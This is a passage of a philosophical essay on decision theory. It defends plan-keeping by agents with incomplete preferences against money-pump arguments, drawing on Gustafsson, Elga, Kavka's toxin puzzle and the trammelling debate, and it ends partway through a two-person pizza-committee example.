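You would refuse bet 1 only if p were at least 0.6. Bet 2 would then be worth at least $5 to you, so you would never refuse both.

Now suppose p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The value of bet 1 then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet 2 from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If you prefer one option to another only when it is better at every value of p in the range, you have a preference gap between each bet and nothing. It seems you may refuse bet 1 when it is offered and then refuse bet 2, ending up with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain. Elga thinks this is plainly irrational. He adds that one can find such a pair of bets for anyone with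 an imprecise degree of belief.

A plan-keeper can avoid it. There are four plans, one for each row of the table. Taking only bet 1 is better than taking both if p is below 0.4, and taking only bet 2 is better than taking both if p is above 0.6. None of these three plans is better than another across the whole range of p, so all three are maximal. Taking neither bet is dominated. No chance event occurs between the two offers, so you will never prefer to leave whichever maximal plan you adopt. If you turned down bet 1 while following such a plan, the plan must have been to take only bet 2, and the conservative rule requires you to take it. The refusal rule also requires this, because by declining bet 1 you turned down a certain $5, which you prefer to nothing.

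Someone who is offered only bet 2 has made no plan and turned nothing down, so she may refuse it. The status quo policy is to keep what you have unless you prefer the alternative. If you are offered both bets in turn, following it means refusing each one and missing the $5, unless you apply the policy to the pair.

### Sally's two situations

Elga describes a rule of this kind, which he credits to Tom Dougherty, though Dougherty did not endorse it. Under this rule, when an agent with imprecise beliefs acts, she also forms a plan that makes her later actions fit with what she has just done, and she follows the plan unless something unforeseen happens.

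Elga's objection uses a woman called Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise degree of belief that it will rain. In one situation she turns down bet 1 and is then offered bet 2. In the other she is offered only bet 2. The planning rule lets her refuse bet 2 in the second situation but not in the first. Yet taking bet 2 would have the same consequences in both situations, and so would refusing it. Her beliefs about rain are the same too. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take the bet in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other.

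The obvious reply is that in the first situation she would be breaking a plan. Elga asks whether she minds breaking her plans. If she does, she cares about something besides money, and the example has changed. If she doesn't, he finds it mysterious why breaking a plan should count against an option. One could insist that rationality forbids breaking plans, but he thinks this is about as plausible as saying that it forbids breaking mirrors.

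This is the clearest form of Gustafsson's challenge at node 4, because Sally's stipulated tastes leave a defender nothing else to appeal to. But the argument relies on the assumption that what rationality requires of people depends only on their beliefs and the features of their options that they care about. The poisoner is a counterexample. Another man may have the same beliefs and care about the same things, but not intend to poison anyone. If neither man intends to buy arsenic, only the poisoner is inconsistent. Intentions can therefore affect what rationality requires of people even when their tastes and beliefs are the same.

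But the poisoner can satisfy the requirement by dropping his end. Likewise, the Sally who turned down bet 1 can drop her plan and refuse bet 2. The planning rule's verdict follows only if she may not drop the plan without a reason. A ban on breaking plans is less arbitrary than a ban on breaking mirrors, since an agent with preference gaps who often drops her plans can expect to lose money. But this shows only that the ban is useful in general. The defender can also appeal to the judgement that refusing both bets is irrational but refusing the first was not, which implies that the mistake lies in refusing the second.

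Elga also considers the idea that refusing bet 1 changes Sally's beliefs. If her range was 10 to 80 percent, it narrows to 60 to 80 percent, and she then prefers to take bet 2. He objects that she has learned nothing about the weather. On this proposal, someone torn between an uncomfortable rain poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho. The conservative rule avoids this objection because the agent keeps the same beliefs and preferences and uses her plan only to choose between options that these leave open.

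Someone might say instead that refusing both bets is an irrational sequence even though each refusal is rational by itself. Elga replies that refusing bet 2 would then complete an irrational sequence in one of Sally's situations but not in the other, so what rationality requires would again differ between the two situations. A defender who gives up Rational Decomposition to help the academic faces the same objection.

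### Replies on behalf of imprecise beliefs

Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise, that a rational person will take at least one of the bets. He asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both and to agree that she has gone wrong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, thinks this is not enough to settle the matter. He argues that the premise does not simply follow from the principle that one should not choose an option when another is better whatever happens, because the agent never chooses between both bets and neither. She first chooses whether to take bet 1, and which bets she ends up with also depends on what she does later.

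This criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a defender of plan-keeping who needs the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. She relies on it to explain why the second refusal is a mistake. If refusing both is merely unfortunate, there is no mistake for the plan to prevent.

Gustafsson's discussion of infinite money pumps gives another reason to be careful with the premise. He imagines an endless series of offers, each of which adds to an agent's money. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she accepts every offer she has to return all of it and pay a further sum. Wherever she stops, she passes up a sure gain, yet her preferences seem beyond criticism. Gustafsson therefore treats exploitability, rather than passing up a sure gain, as a sign of irrationality. Someone who refuses both of Elga's bets pays nothing and only fails to collect $5.

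The point has limited force, because Elga's series has only two offers and anyone could collect the $5. One can also turn the missed gain into a loss. Suppose Sally has the range from 10 to 80 percent and already holds both bets, which together guarantee her $5. Someone offers to take them from her one at a time for nothing. When she is asked to give up bet 1, she has a gap between the certain $5 and bet 2 alone. When she is asked to give up bet 2, she has a gap between that bet and nothing. If she agrees both times, she has given away $5.

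Chandler also replies that some rules for imprecise beliefs do make the agent take a bet. One such rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the agent's range. Suppose Sally follows this rule and knows that she will.

1. If she refuses bet 1, she will compare bet 2, whose lowest value is a loss of $7.50, with nothing. She will refuse it and end up with $0.
2. If she accepts bet 1, then adding bet 2 gives her $5 for certain, whereas stopping there could be worth as little as a loss of $5. She will take bet 2 and end up with $5.
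3. So she accepts bet 1, and then bet 2.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that this rule escapes his argument. He notes that agents who follow it violate some classical axioms and will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For the academic, the more basic drawback is that the rule gives every option a single score, so an agent who follows it has no incomplete preferences to defend.

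The same is true of a rule that Elga rejects, which has Sally bet as if her degree of belief were 45 percent, the midpoint of her range. She would value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga objects that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify an exact price. In his corrections, he adds that, as Sarah Moss showed, people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet like someone with precise beliefs.

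The rule that suits preference gaps permits any maximal option. Chandler proves that it allows an agent to refuse both bets, even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, that she will remember her first choice, and that her beliefs about H won't change. To rule this out, she needs something more, such as a plan. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A plan-keeper should reject the assumption that Sally's two situations must be alike, which is the same as separability.

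### What separability rests on

Verbeek traces separability to the forward-looking nature of deliberation. A rational agent cares about the outcomes of her choices, so she should judge each way of continuing as if it were a new plan starting at that point.

This explains well why a past choice shouldn't outweigh a preference between outcomes, but not why the past shouldn't count when the outcomes leave two options open. At node 4 the academic has looked ahead as carefully as anyone could, and she still has no preference. Separability adds that nothing else can then make one of the options irrational, a claim that doesn't follow from a concern for outcomes.

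So a defender can replace separability with a weaker principle. An agent must always choose an option that is maximal among those still available, but her past choices may rule out some of the maximal ones. The conservative rule satisfies this principle, because it applies only when the agent prefers nothing to what she planned. The principle also leaves Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences intact. The candidate in the dean's office would still have to take the assistant professorship at his last node, since he prefers it, and he would still pay $20 at the first. Gustafsson's other arguments would be more affected, because his argument for transitivity relies on completeness, and his arguments for continuity and for the stronger versions of independence rely on both completeness and transitivity.

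The money that plan-keepers save doesn't show that they are right to reject separability. McClennen's pragmatic argument assumes that a way of choosing is rational if it succeeds, but Verbeek argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. He draws on the philosopher David Velleman's argument that picking a way of choosing because it succeeds is itself a practical choice, and that one would already need to know how to make such choices rationally.

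Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality gives a more radical reason to ignore the past. On this theory, rational requirements apply to a person at a moment, and her earlier choices have no more authority over her than another person's would. Suppose one stranger refuses bet 1 and another refuses bet 2. They miss $5 between them, but neither is irrational. If one person at two times is like two strangers, it isn't irrational for her to refuse both bets. The theory therefore supports separability but undermines the judgements that Elga and Gustafsson combine with separability, that it is irrational to refuse both bets and that it is irrational to go on and then take A minus $100. Even on Hedden's theory, a plan that the academic still holds is part of her present state of mind, so she could be at fault for acting against it, though not for having dropped it a moment before.

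Giving up separability raises problems. One is Sally's problem, that two people with the same prospects, tastes and beliefs can face different requirements because of what they did earlier. Another is that the agent has to remember her past. If the academic has forgotten at node 4 that she turned down B, she can hardly be at fault for taking it with a $100 loss. If she falsely remembers turning it down, it is unclear whether what she may rationally choose depends on what happened or on what she thinks happened.

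Another question is how far back past choices should count. A money pump starts at node 1 by stipulation, but careers have no such starting point. Suppose that at 25 the academic turned down a research post that paid more than any she has heard of since. At 50 she has to choose between two posts, one of which is a slightly worse version of the post she refused. The refusal rule forbids her to take it, which gives a great deal of weight to a decision she made 25 years earlier. If separability holds, the question of how far back to look doesn't arise. The conservative rule handles it better than the refusal rule does, because it binds her only to what she decided about offers she foresaw, and at 25 she had no plan that covered her choices at 50.

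## Whether keeping a plan requires a commitment device

On the constraint form of resolute choice, an agent who has adopted a plan can no longer deviate from it. If the academic's plan bound her in this way, she would not need a reason to refuse the exploiter's last offer, because she could not accept it. The constraint form would also help the candidate in the dean's office, who could plan to decline every offer and would then be unable to take the assistant professorship, even though he prefers it. It also avoids the dispute over separability, because an offer the agent can no longer accept is not part of the tree ahead of her.

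### Binding as an option with a price

Gustafsson objects that people who have made a plan still seem able to depart from it, even if they never do. Someone who has decided to skip dessert can still order it. The constraint form implies that she can't, which confuses what she will do with what she is able to do.

His second objection is that a commitment device would change the decision tree. In the Precaution Money Pump, the academic can accept or decline at each of the four nodes. If she could also do something at node 1 that removed the later offers, the tree should list this as a further option, just as sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast and sailing past them untied are different options for Homer's Odysseus. An agent who avoids exploitation by binding herself therefore does so in a different tree, and she is as vulnerable as before in the original one.

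Adding the option doesn't save her either, because it may have a price. Suppose that a lawyer offers the academic an irrevocable contract that keeps her in the teaching post (A), for a fee of $150. She now has three options at node 1:

| Option at node 1 | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Sign the contract | A minus $150 |
| Pay off the exploiter | A minus $100 |
| Decline and go on unbound | A minus $200 or the research post (B), on Gustafsson's reasoning |

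She prefers losing $100 to losing $150, so she does not sign. She then faces the same choice as before and, by Gustafsson's argument, again pays the exploiter. If the contract cost $50, she would sign it, but she would still have paid for a post she could have kept for nothing. A free contract would protect her, but the money-pump argument needs only one possible tree in which her preferences force a loss on her.

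Suppose the contract could bind her to the research post instead. Because she has a preference gap between B minus $150 and A minus $100, a $150 fee does not rule this contract out. On the two rankings used earlier, which disagree by $1,000 each way about the two posts, the fee would have to exceed $1,100 before she preferred paying the exploiter to signing. But signing would still leave her worse off than the plan to end with B, which would have got her the same post without a fee.

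This looks decisive against the constraint form, but it does not work against every kind of planning. A plan under the conservative rule leaves every later offer open and changes no outcome, so it adds no branch to the tree, even if it affects what the academic does at node 4. Declining with a plan is therefore not a separate option for which the exploiter could charge $150. To charge for the plan, the exploiter would have to detect what she intends and fine her for intending it. An agent with orthodox preferences would also lose money if someone fined her for looking ahead.

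### What a device has to overcome

Odysseus needs the rope because he will want to steer towards the Sirens. A commitment device against temptation has to remove the tempting option or make the later self prefer the plan. If the candidate would pay up to $400 at his last node to have the assistant professorship rather than the full one, a penalty has to be more than $400 to deter him from taking the assistant professorship.

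The academic has no such preference to overcome, because in a tree without chance events she never comes to prefer leaving a maximal plan. She may still leave it, though.

A small penalty would not guarantee that she keeps to her plan. If she had to pay $50 for accepting the exploiter's last offer, she would be choosing at node 4 between A and B minus $150, and she would still have a preferential gap between them. On the two rankings, she would prefer A only if the penalty exceeded $900. A penalty that large would work, but her preferences would then settle the choice and she would no longer be relying on her plan.

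Some agents with complete preferences need a commitment device more than the academic does. An agent who faces Gustafsson's endless series of offers has no maximal plan, since wherever she plans to stop, one more trade would be better. Gustafsson cites a claim by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that an agent who can neither bind herself nor influence her later choices must accept every offer and take the loss. He disagrees, because an agent who foresaw that she would accept them all would refuse the first. But he grants that a plan to stop after some arbitrary number of trades would not stop her, because at that point she would prefer to go on. The academic's choice between the plan for A and the plan for B is just as arbitrary, but she doesn't later prefer to abandon the plan she chose.

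### Memory and trust in oneself

Without a commitment device, the academic has to remember her plan at node 4 and be disposed to follow it. To decline the first offer with any confidence, she also needs reason to trust that she will remember the plan and follow it.

McClennen explains commitment as a psychological disposition to follow a rule. Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that even a disposition depends on evaluation and memory. The agent must continue to rank following the plan above leaving it, and must remember how both compare with having to bind herself in advance. The academic can meet something like the second condition, since she can remember that without a plan she would have paid the exploiter $100. But she can't meet the first, because she never ranks A above B minus $100. The first condition seems too strong for her case, since people can be disposed to take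 the same seat on the bus every morning without thinking it better than the others. The academic needs only to remember which post she picked and to be in the habit of treating such questions as settled.

How much she would lose by forgetting her plan depends on when she forgets it. Suppose she has planned to end with A and forgets this at node 2. She can still reach A and B at full salary, so if she makes a new plan she will rule out A minus $200. If she forgets at node 3, she can again plan for either post without losing anything. If she forgets at node 4, a new plan doesn't protect her, because only A and B minus $100 are left and both are maximal. If she tosses a coin, she has an even chance of ending up with the research post for $100 less than she could have had.

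The earlier calculation can be adapted to show how much risk of forgetting she can accept. Let m be the probability that she will have forgotten her plan at node 4 and will toss a coin. She then ends up with B minus $100 with probability m/2, and otherwise keeps A. On the ranking that puts the teaching post $1,000 ahead, declining at node 1 is better than paying $100 whenever

100(1 − m/2) > 1,000 · m/2,

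that is, whenever m is less than 2/11, or about 18 percent. The other ranking favours declining whatever m is. So she prefers to decline as long as she has less than an 18 percent chance of forgetting. If the risk is higher, she has a gap between declining and paying.

She may also be able to work out what her plan was. Only one path leads to each node of a decision tree, so if she knows the tree and that she is at node 4, she knows that she turned down B at node 3. If she had planned to end with B, she would have stopped there, so she must have planned to end with A, assuming that she doesn't adopt dominated plans. This is like the forward induction that Gustafsson rejects, but she uses her past choice only as evidence of what she intended. She needs to know even less to follow the refusal rule, only that she turned down B. So forgetting her plan is a problem only if she has also lost track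 of where she is in the tree.

She could guard against this by leaving herself a note. A note isn't a commitment device, because it doesn't remove or penalise any option. It wouldn't have helped Odysseus, whose problem wasn't that he might forget his plan.

### The toxin puzzle

The toxin puzzle also raises the question of whether someone can form an intention without a commitment device. In Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you $1 million if a brain scanner finds at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The money would be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you would be free to change your mind.

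One solution is to make not drinking even worse than the day's illness. You could sign an agreement to give all your money to the political party you like least unless you drink the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. Kavka concludes that, without such tricks, you will find it impossible or extremely difficult to form the intention. He thinks of intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. At midnight you already know you will have no reason to drink the toxin the next day.

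In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin and will then drink it. He begins with two farmers, one who needs help with his harvest next week and another who needs help with hers a fortnight from now. Both would do better if they helped each other. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so once she has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping her. If he always does whatever is best from the moment of choice onward, he can't sincerely promise to help. She can see this, so they each harvest alone.

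To avoid this result, Gauthier judges whole courses of action. He holds that it is rational to make a commitment if one expects to do better by making it and carrying it out than by making none, and that one should then choose only among actions compatible with it. A person who gets $1 million and is ill for a day is better off than if she had never formed the intention, so she should form it and drink.

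Gauthier supports this by imagining that you could be strapped to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and a lock timed to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as evidence of your intention, the money would be worth a miserable night. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind, which gets you the same money without the bad night. But the couch works because you can't get up. If you can still refuse the toxin after making up your mind, whether making up your mind works depends on what you will do in the morning.

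Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, accepts that the intention to drink is rational and that intending and drinking is better than doing neither. He denies that this makes it rational to drink, because once the money is in your account, drinking gains you nothing and gives you a day of pain. The obvious alternative is to intend to drink and then change your mind. Gauthier replies that nobody can choose this course of action, since a person who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. Levy answers that the best available course may still contain an irrational step. He seems to be right, because the fact that you can't plan to change your mind doesn't show that changing it would be a mistake.

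Other explanations of why you can't form the intention focus on the kind of reason the money provides. In *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, Semerani (2025) describes the view that the money is a state-given reason, one that comes from the benefits of being in the state of intending, and that such reasons aren't real reasons for intentions. On this view the academic's reason for her plan is legitimate, because she keeps the teaching post at full salary only if she actually declines the offers, and nobody pays her just for intending to keep it.

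### A gap between drinking and not drinking

Now suppose the drink makes the academic ill for a day but also brings back clear memories of her mostly forgotten childhood. She has a preference gap between drinking it and leaving it, and adding $100 to either option would not make her prefer it. The billionaire makes her the same offer.

Kavka holds that you can't intend to do something you have no reason to do, at least when you have substantial reasons not to. This obstacle no longer applies, because the academic has reasons to drink as well as reasons not to, and her preferences leave the choice open. She can choose on the basis of the billionaire's money, as she might choose by tossing a coin. When the afternoon comes, the conservative rule requires her to drink, and she can do so without acting against her preferences.

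The closest published case is Mele's (1992) in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*. His character Ted is convinced that an evil genius will make him swallow any non-lethal toxin near him. Ted therefore expects to drink the billionaire's toxin anyway, and he doesn't care whether he does so intentionally. The $1 million gives him a reason to choose to drink it intentionally. Once he has formed that intention, he has no reason to abandon it, because doing so would not spare him the illness. Mele also supposes that Ted, like his sister Wilma, keeps each intention intact and unforgotten until he carries it out or deliberately gives it up, and that he can't deliberately give one up without a reason. So at midnight Ted can be confident that he will drink the toxin intentionally.

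If the academic is like Wilma, she has grounds to trust herself without a device. But Mele stipulates Wilma's trait, and Broome thinks people may repudiate an intention without any reason. Suppose the academic usually reopens such questions and knows it. At midnight she expects that she might well leave the drink alone, so it is doubtful that she intends to drink it. Mele also holds that once Ted has the money, it is neither rational nor irrational for him to go on intending to drink. He is simply stuck with the intention. Ted's case therefore supports the claim that someone can be sure of keeping to a plan, but not the claim that abandoning it would be a mistake.

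A preference gap can protect a plan against small inducements that would upset it under indifference like Ted's. Suppose the academic had been indifferent between drinking and not drinking, and someone offered her $100 at noon to leave the vial alone. She would then prefer to leave it, and if she had foreseen the offer, she could not have been confident at midnight that she would drink. With a preference gap, the $100 doesn't give her a preference for leaving the vial, so under the conservative rule she should still drink.

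Preferential gaps do make Gauthier's condition for committing oneself less clear. He says that a commitment is rational if one expects to do better with it than without it, and also that a rational agent can't commit herself to something that would leave her worse off. In the Precaution Money Pump, the academic would have ended up with A minus $100 if she had made no plan. The plan to end with A meets both conditions, because she prefers A to A minus $100. The plan to end with B meets only the second, because she finds B neither better nor worse than A minus $100.

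### Agreement between successive selves

Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes a procedure for making resolute choice work when an agent's beliefs are imprecise. It treats the agent as a series of selves, one for each node, who have to agree on a strategy. Each self has preferences about how to continue from its own node, and will give up only a limited amount for the sake of agreement. What they have in common is an interest in avoiding dominated strategies. The simpler of his two versions works as follows:

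1. List some strategies that are not dominated, and cut from the tree every choice that belongs to none of them.
2. Start with the last choices and work backwards. At each node, find the best continuation still on the list, and strike out any strategy whose continuation is worse by more than the self at that node will accept.
3. At the first node, choose the best strategy that remains. If none remains, the selves have failed to agree.

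In the academic's tree, the plan for A and the plan for B are both still available after the first step. Jaffray's selves give each strategy a score. The academic's selves can't do that, but we can let them reject a plan whenever they prefer another continuation. None of them prefers another, so both plans remain available even if no self will give up anything.

The procedure finds the man with the raffle ticket a good plan but doesn't ensure that he will carry it out. For him, exchanging the ticket before the draw dominates waiting and then selling it for cash, so the first step removes the sale from the decision tree. His later self then compares keeping the ticket only with the remaining options, and has no objection. But the organiser will still offer him the $2,400, and he will still prefer it. Jaffray recognises that a person has to find the chosen strategy psychologically acceptable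 when the time comes, and he calls his proposal tentative.

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra had compared the selves to players in a non-cooperative game, which leads to sophisticated choice. Jaffray doubts the comparison because the selves are parts of one mind and can't hide their intentions from each other, so they can't bluff or betray one another. He is hopeful that they can cooperate. But this openness helps only if what the earlier self sees is reassuring. The man with the raffle ticket can see that he will want the cash, whereas the academic can see that she will have no preference for leaving her plan.

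Bermúdez (2010), in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, objects more generally that the perspective from which resolute choice seems compelling is not the one from which it could guide action. The raffle fits this description, since the man judges his plan best before the draw but has to act on it afterwards.

The academic's perspective also changes. At node 1 she can see that keeping to a plan will save her $100, but at node 4 she can see only two options that she can't rank. This supports Gustafsson's view that leaving the plan would not be irrational. The plan can still guide her, though, since she has to choose somehow and prefers neither option. She could toss a coin at node 4 instead, but at node 1 she could not have known how it would land.

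## Whether keeping a plan amounts to completing one's preferences

If the academic has planned to keep the teaching post (A), she turns down the research post (B) minus $100 at node 4 of the Precaution Money Pump. Someone who preferred A would do the same. A critic may therefore suspect that plan-keeping protects her from the pump only by removing the gap in her preferences that it was supposed to defend. The charge could be that she changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, that she keeps them but behaves as if they were complete, or that she would do better to complete them. These charges need separate answers.

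### Adopting a plan and changing one's preferences

On the revision form of resolute choice, an agent who adopts a plan comes to prefer following it at every later node. The academic who plans to keep A would then prefer A to B and to B minus $100, and so would turn the exploiter away. Gustafsson accepts that this works but thinks "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because preferences still seem irrational if agents who have them must adopt others to escape exploitation.

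One reply is that people have no view about most pairs of options until they have to choose, so replacing a gap with a preference at that point is just making up one's mind. Gustafsson answers that the academic has already compared the two posts, so she would be overturning the result of that comparison rather than forming a first opinion. He also objects, as he does to the constraint form, that revising one's preferences is an extra option on which the exploiter can set a price.

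Neither objection applies to the conservative rule if the academic's preferences stay the same. That depends on reliably choosing A over B minus $100 being different from preferring A. If preferring were nothing more than reliable choosing, her plan would give her a new preference. But preferences also affect what people will pay. Gustafsson himself assumes that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it.

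Suppose that the exploiter's clerk records 5 percent of refusals as acceptances, and that the academic discovers this at node 4. For $1 she can have her refusal double-checked, which reduces the risk to 1 percent. On the two rankings used earlier, A is worth $1,100 more than B minus $100 on one and $900 less on the other. Paying the dollar moves 4 percentage points of probability towards A, so its value on the two rankings is

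0.04 · 1,100 − 1 = 43

−0.04 · 900 − 1 = −37.

The rankings disagree, so she does not prefer to pay. If adopting the plan had made her prefer A to B minus $100 by more than $25, she would have paid. She therefore reliably chooses A without the preference that usually explains such choices.

Chang's idea that a commitment can create a reason is harder to classify. If the academic commits herself to teaching and responds to the reason this gives her, she will prefer A at node 4 and will probably pay the dollar. If a post she has committed herself to counts as a different option from the same post before the commitment, she has not revised any preference, and her defence belongs to the fine-grained form. If it counts as the same option, she has replaced a gap with a preference, and her defence belongs to the revision form. Gustafsson's verdict seems too quick here, because someone who gains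 a new reason and changes her preferences to fit it does not admit that her old preferences were mistaken. Still, the academic's protection now comes from a preference, so an academic who has the same gap but makes no such commitment needs another defence.

### A compromise that no weighting favours

Even if the academic's preferences don't change, she may act exactly like someone whose preferences have no gaps. To see how far this is true, suppose that she judges posts by two values, teaching and research. She prefers one post to another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. She has three offers:

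| Post | Teaching | Research |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 |
| Z | 4 | 4 |

She has a preferential gap between each pair of options. She prefers no option to Z, so she can plan to end with Z and keep to that plan under the conservative rule.

Compare her with someone who gives teaching a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and research a weight of 1 − w, and then picks the post with the highest total. The totals are

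X: 10w

Y: 10(1 − w)

Z: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Whatever w is, either X or Y has a total of at least 5, so no weighting of the two values makes Z best. An academic who takes Z therefore does something this other person would never do.

A complete ranking of another kind could still put Z first. For example, multiplying the two scores gives 16 for Z and 0 for the others. When all the options are certain, every maximal option is at the top of some complete ranking. But the academic can also toss a coin and take X on heads and Y on tails. Her expected score is then 5 on each value, which beats Z on both. If she ranks gambles by their expected scores, she prefers the coin toss to Z, so Z is no longer maximal. The ranking that multiplies scores conflicts with this preference, so it is not a completion of her preferences.

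The scores here are utilities, and each is meant to include her attitude to risk on that value already. The certainty of a mixed post may seem a natural reason to prefer it to a gamble between extremes, but if she would give up some expected score on a value for that certainty, her scores are wrong.

The coin toss illustrates the general result that, for any undominated plan, the values can be weighted so that no other plan has a higher total score. A finite decision tree offers finitely many plans, each with a score on each value. By randomising between plans, the agent can also achieve any weighted average of their scores. With two values, these possibilities form a polygon on a graph with teaching on one axis and research on the other. A plan is undominated if no point in the polygon is at least as good on both values and better on one. All such plans lie along the upper right-hand boundary,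 and through each of them one can draw a downward-sloping straight line with no part of the polygon above it. The slope of the line gives a weight for each value, and every point on the line has the same weighted total. Since the rest of the polygon is on or below the line, no other plan has a higher total.

So every undominated plan is best, or ties for best, under some weighting that gives each value positive weight. This also holds with more than two values. In the example, the undominated plans are X, Y and every way of randomising between them, and they all have a total of 5 when the values are weighted equally.

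An observer who watches the academic carry out an undominated plan in one tree can't tell that she has a gap in her preferences, because some person with complete preferences could always have done the same. This does not refute the defence, since that person's preferences differ from hers. But it does mean that her money is safe for the same reason as that person's.

The result depends on how she ranks gambles, and an agent with gaps in her preferences could rank them differently. According to a principle called Statewise Maximality, an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome she disprefers. However the coin lands, the academic does not disprefer Z to the post she would have got by tossing. The principle therefore allows her to take Z instead of tossing the coin, and no weighting would fit this one choice.

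*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against Statewise Maximality with cases like this one. One ticket gives the academic A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Another gives her B plus $1 on heads and A plus $1 on tails. However the coin lands, she has a gap between what the two tickets pay, so the principle allows her to take the first. But the second gives her the same chances of A plus $1 and B plus $1 as the first gives her of A and B. The paper argues that rationality requires her to prefer the second, which is hard to deny. But this requirement doesn't settle the choice between Z and the coin toss, because she does not prefer X or Y to Z. The claim that she should prefer the toss needs the stronger assumption that she ranks gambles by their expected scores.

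### What a second tree can reveal

Suppose the academic planned to end with B, carried out the plan, and later faces a new choice between A plus $100 and B. If she had been indifferent between the posts, she would take A plus $100. If her plan had made her prefer B to A by more than $100, she would take B again. With a preferential gap between the posts, she can take either.

An observer therefore cannot detect the gap in her preferences from one choice, but may be able to from several. Suppose she takes B over A plus $100 on one occasion and A over B on another. The first time, she chooses as if B were worth at least $100 more than A, and the second time as if A were worth at least as much as B. No fixed weighting fits both choices. Her plan for the earlier decision tree does not prevent this, because it covered only that tree. The gap remains, and she can make a new plan that settles it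 the other way.

The refusal rule carries over from one tree to the next, whereas the conservative rule lapses when a plan ends. Once the agent has turned down B at full salary, for instance, she may not end up with B minus $100, so she must choose A over it. In general, the refusal rule settles a choice across a gap when she has already turned down something that she prefers to one option but not to the other. As she turns down more options, fewer gaps remain that she can settle either way. After enough refusals she would act as if her preferences were complete, though that might take more offers than anyone receives in a lifetime.

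### A whole life as one tree

A critic can say that dividing a life into separate decision trees is arbitrary. If all the choices an agent will ever face belong to one large tree, the result about weightings applies to her whole life.

Suppose the academic has two choices this year. In the autumn she can teach a course, worth 3 for teaching, or write a short paper, worth 1 for research. In the spring she can teach a seminar, worth 1 for teaching, or write a long paper, worth 3 for research.

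| Autumn | Spring | Teaching | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Seminar | 4 | 0 |
| Course | Long paper | 3 | 3 |
| Short paper | Seminar | 1 | 1 |
| Short paper | Long paper | 0 | 4 |

She has a gap in the autumn and another in the spring. If she treats the two choices separately, she may write the short paper and then teach the seminar, without preferring the alternative either time. But she ends up with 1 on each value when she could have had 3. If she had considered the year as a whole, she would have rejected this plan.

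If scores simply add up over time, the same holds over any period that she plans in advance. An undominated plan for the period is best under some weighting, and each choice in it must be best under that same weighting, because otherwise changing the choice would raise the total. She revealed her gap by taking B rather than A plus $100 and then A rather than B, which gave her one spell in each post. The opposite choices would have given her one spell in each post and an extra $100. A plan-keeper who had foreseen both choices would therefore have avoided this pattern.

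*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the term "trammelling concern" for the worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences will come to behave as if it had none. The article agrees that a new tree is only a continuation of the old one, but distinguishes the choices an agent makes from the choices that were permissible for it. In its example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it picked its direction arbitrarily and could have picked the other. Similarly, the academic could have planned a life of teaching, a life of research or one of many mixtures, so living out one of these plans doesn't show that she preferred it.

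This is right about her preferences. It is less effective against the charge about her behaviour, since it allows that picking a plan at the start can settle everything a completion would have. A critic could say that she has in effect completed her preferences. The difference is that nothing in her preferences favoured the weighting that her choices happen to fit. She could have picked another plan, and so made choices that fitted a different weighting, without making a mistake.

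No one knows the whole decision tree of their life. For agents who meet options they had not considered, in trees without chance events, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves limits on how closely their behaviour can come to resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. Completion takes place only if new options appear, and its amount cannot exceed a limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options. There are always some sets of options on which the agent never completes its preferences. Scores may also not be additive. Someone who values a career devoted to a single subject would object to scoring ten years of teaching and ten years of research by adding the scores of the two parts.

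### Whether gaps give a reason for completing them

The remaining charge is that an agent with gaps would do better by its own lights without them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that such agents play strictly dominated strategies. Their example is a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

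| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David can occasionally trade their pizza for one with another topping, and either can veto a trade. Their committee acts like an agent with preferential gaps. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, because both members do, but it has a gap between anchovy and each of these. John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. So the committee never gets from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both members would like to make that switch.

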